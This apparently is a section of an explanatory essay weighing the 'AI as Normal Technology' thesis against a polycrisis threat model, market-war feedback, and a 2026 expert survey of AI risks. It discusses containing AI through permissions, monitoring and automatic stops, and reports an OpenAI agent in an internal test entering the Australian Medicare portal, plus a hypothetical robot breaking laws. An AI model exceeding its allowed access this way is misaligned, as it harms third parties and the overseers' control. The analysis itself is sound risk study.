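The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chess is a misleading model for AI. Computers dominate chess, they write, because fast calculation matters so much in the game, and they think few real-world tasks are like this. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed societies profoundly but over decades.

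As tests, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. An experiment in which AI persuades people to give money to charity would not refute the prediction about persuasion, because people often do that willingly. A system that could not outperform people at either task would struggle to carry out Musk's hypothetical, which depends on both.

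The essay also distinguishes capability from power, which it defines as the ability to modify one's environment. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop capable systems from gaining power, whereas many people who fear superintelligence assume that a sufficiently capable system will gain it and so try to give the system safe goals. An organisation can give an AI system only the permissions its task requires, monitor what it does, and make it stop automatically when it crosses a limit. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that an AI system could not remove such limits by improving its own design, because the limits are outside the system.

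They expect slow adoption to help as well. Organisations have to redesign their work around a new technology, and where mistakes have serious consequences, they first want to see it work reliably in less important tasks. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it control of a factory.

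Narayanan and Kapoor class concentration of power as a systemic risk, along with inequality and mass surveillance. They say that such risks matter more if AI is a normal technology, because people will use it to pursue their own interests. They also warn that keeping powerful AI in few hands, to guard against a runaway system, would itself concentrate power. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Similarly, astronomers briefly gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting Earth, but better measurements in 2025 ruled out the impact.

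Narayanan and Kapoor's own thesis is also hard to test. The guide accepts that it is "almost tautological" and advises readers not to become more sceptical of it because of a new breakthrough. They also decline to give concrete scenarios for 2035 or 2045. In the critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that gradual effects do not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. A slow start would also not rule out the later acceleration that Forethought considers possible.

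### What 2026 adds

The economic part of the thesis has held up well so far. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to him, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute). He observed that US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. In March, the Bank of England committee found that AI adoption did not yet pose a systemic risk, which is also consistent with AI spreading slowly through finance.

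The OpenAI intrusions are harder to reconcile with the thesis. According to the guide, AI's risks appear when people deploy it, not when they develop it, but the agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal was part of an internal test. OpenAI paused training of its latest models, much as one would expect from the paperclip example, but only months after the intrusion. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the agent had too much access to the internet, and that both this engineering failure and its remedy are ordinary. That would support the advice to limit permissions, but it would also mean that a leading developer had not followed it.

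Slow adoption would delay a coup by military robots or an economy that outgrows the world, but it offers no protection against forgery or cyberattacks. As Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out, an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The risk then depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. They call for much more spending on the defences of hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. They think restricting AI models would delay attackers by a few months at most, because open-weight models follow so closely behind the best closed ones.

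The original essay leaves out military AI, so it offers little guidance on war. Ukraine's army has adopted ground robots quickly because soldiers sent in their place are often killed, and armed forces at war may accept failures that a hospital would not.

### Lesser harms that combine

AI might cause a catastrophe even if it spreads gradually and never tries to take over. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, starts from a world in which no single actor dominates, change is slow enough for people to follow, and AI agents do not pursue unlimited goals. He then makes three claims:

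- AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and greater inequality.
- Together they will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- The total could be an existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity's long-term potential. A permanent dictatorship would count.

Bales's argument depends mostly on the second claim, that some harms would weaken a society's ability to deal with the others. Inequality and unemployment could cause unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, much as the peaks of COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people, who could pay for private hospitals and guarded homes, would have less reason to act. Disinformation could prevent everyone else from agreeing on what was wrong. A small group with the best AI could then accumulate power while the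 institutions that might have stopped it were failing or busy.

Under the five-step test, one weakness makes several corrections fail at once. It would also make a takeover by misaligned AI easier, because the system would need less skill to overcome a society weakened in this way.

Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, and compares his work to NASA's study of how a space mission could fail. He deliberately leaves out most of the ways in which AI could help, such as stronger cyber defence. He also acknowledges that harms can offset each other, since a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents worse harm. He therefore shows how lesser harms could add up to a catastrophe, but gives no reason to think they usually would.

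### A market shock and a war

Bales does not discuss whether a financial crisis and a conflict could reinforce each other, but war can disrupt markets. As Europe mobilised in July 1914, investors sold so heavily that the London and New York stock exchanges closed for more than four months.

A market shock is less likely to cause a war, and can end one. In 1956 a run on the pound, and America's refusal to help, pushed Britain to stop its attack on Egypt. The financial crisis of 2008 did not lead to a war between major powers.

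The Great Depression is the strongest case for the kind of interaction Bales describes. The Nazi share of the German vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932, as millions lost their jobs. After a fire at the parliament building in February 1933, Hitler's government suspended civil liberties by an emergency decree that stayed in force until 1945. Economic collapse, political violence and emergency powers together produced a dictatorship that ended only with defeat in war. But this followed years of mass unemployment, and a market crash alone would probably not have been enough.

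AI could link financial and military shocks more closely. Suppose automated traders crashed Taiwanese and American share prices during a naval standoff. Officials might suspect a Chinese cyberattack and put forces on alert, which would trigger more automated selling. Treasury officials who might have calmed the markets would be busy with the standoff.

Market turmoil and conflict could plausibly worsen each other during an already dangerous week, but a pause in trading and a quick investigation would probably break the cycle. The crash of May 2010 and the market falls that followed hoaxes in 2013 and 2023 all reversed within minutes. Markets and conflict seem more likely to worsen each other over months, if a crash led to bank failures and unemployment and a government used the emergency to gain powers that it then kept.

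### What 272 experts expected

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 specialists from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Participants came from universities, companies, governments and civil society. They rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

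The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), for the period to September 2030. They did this once on the assumption that nobody would introduce further measures against AI risks, and once on the assumption that governments and organisations would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or a global collapse of democracy. The five risks with the highest average severity were:

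| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures (95% interval) | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

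The intervals overlap so much that the order within the table means little. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%). Some thought power centralisation would persist despite new measures because the developers of AI are often best placed to benefit from it.

These categories are broader than the scenarios in question. "Power centralisation" includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which a later government could reverse. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a state's autonomous weapons and a lone criminal's malware, and the table has no separate entry for war between states. The financial threshold is also low for market events. The White House hoax of 2013 briefly caused a paper loss above it, though a loss that reversed within minutes might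 not count as damage. Grey and Segerie, by contrast, reserve "catastrophic" for harm to about a tenth of the world's population.

The percentages also cannot simply be combined. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe from those 18 would be above 85% if they were independent, but could be little more than 20% if the catastrophes all tended to happen together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about this combined chance, and say that the outcomes are probably correlated.

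Experts on a risk may also overestimate it. Some participants had nominated themselves, and people who choose to study a danger, or to answer a survey about it, may be more worried than their colleagues. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave about 0.4%. According to Saeri and colleagues, tournaments that defined catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though the higher threshold accounts for part of the difference.

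A survey like this can show which dangers specialists take most seriously and how much they expect modest precautions to help, but not how often such catastrophes happen, because there are no past cases to count. The experts also answered before the intrusions and pauses of 2026. Some of their estimates will be easy to check in September 2030, since deaths and financial losses can be counted. Finding out whether a concentration of power was permanent could take decades longer.
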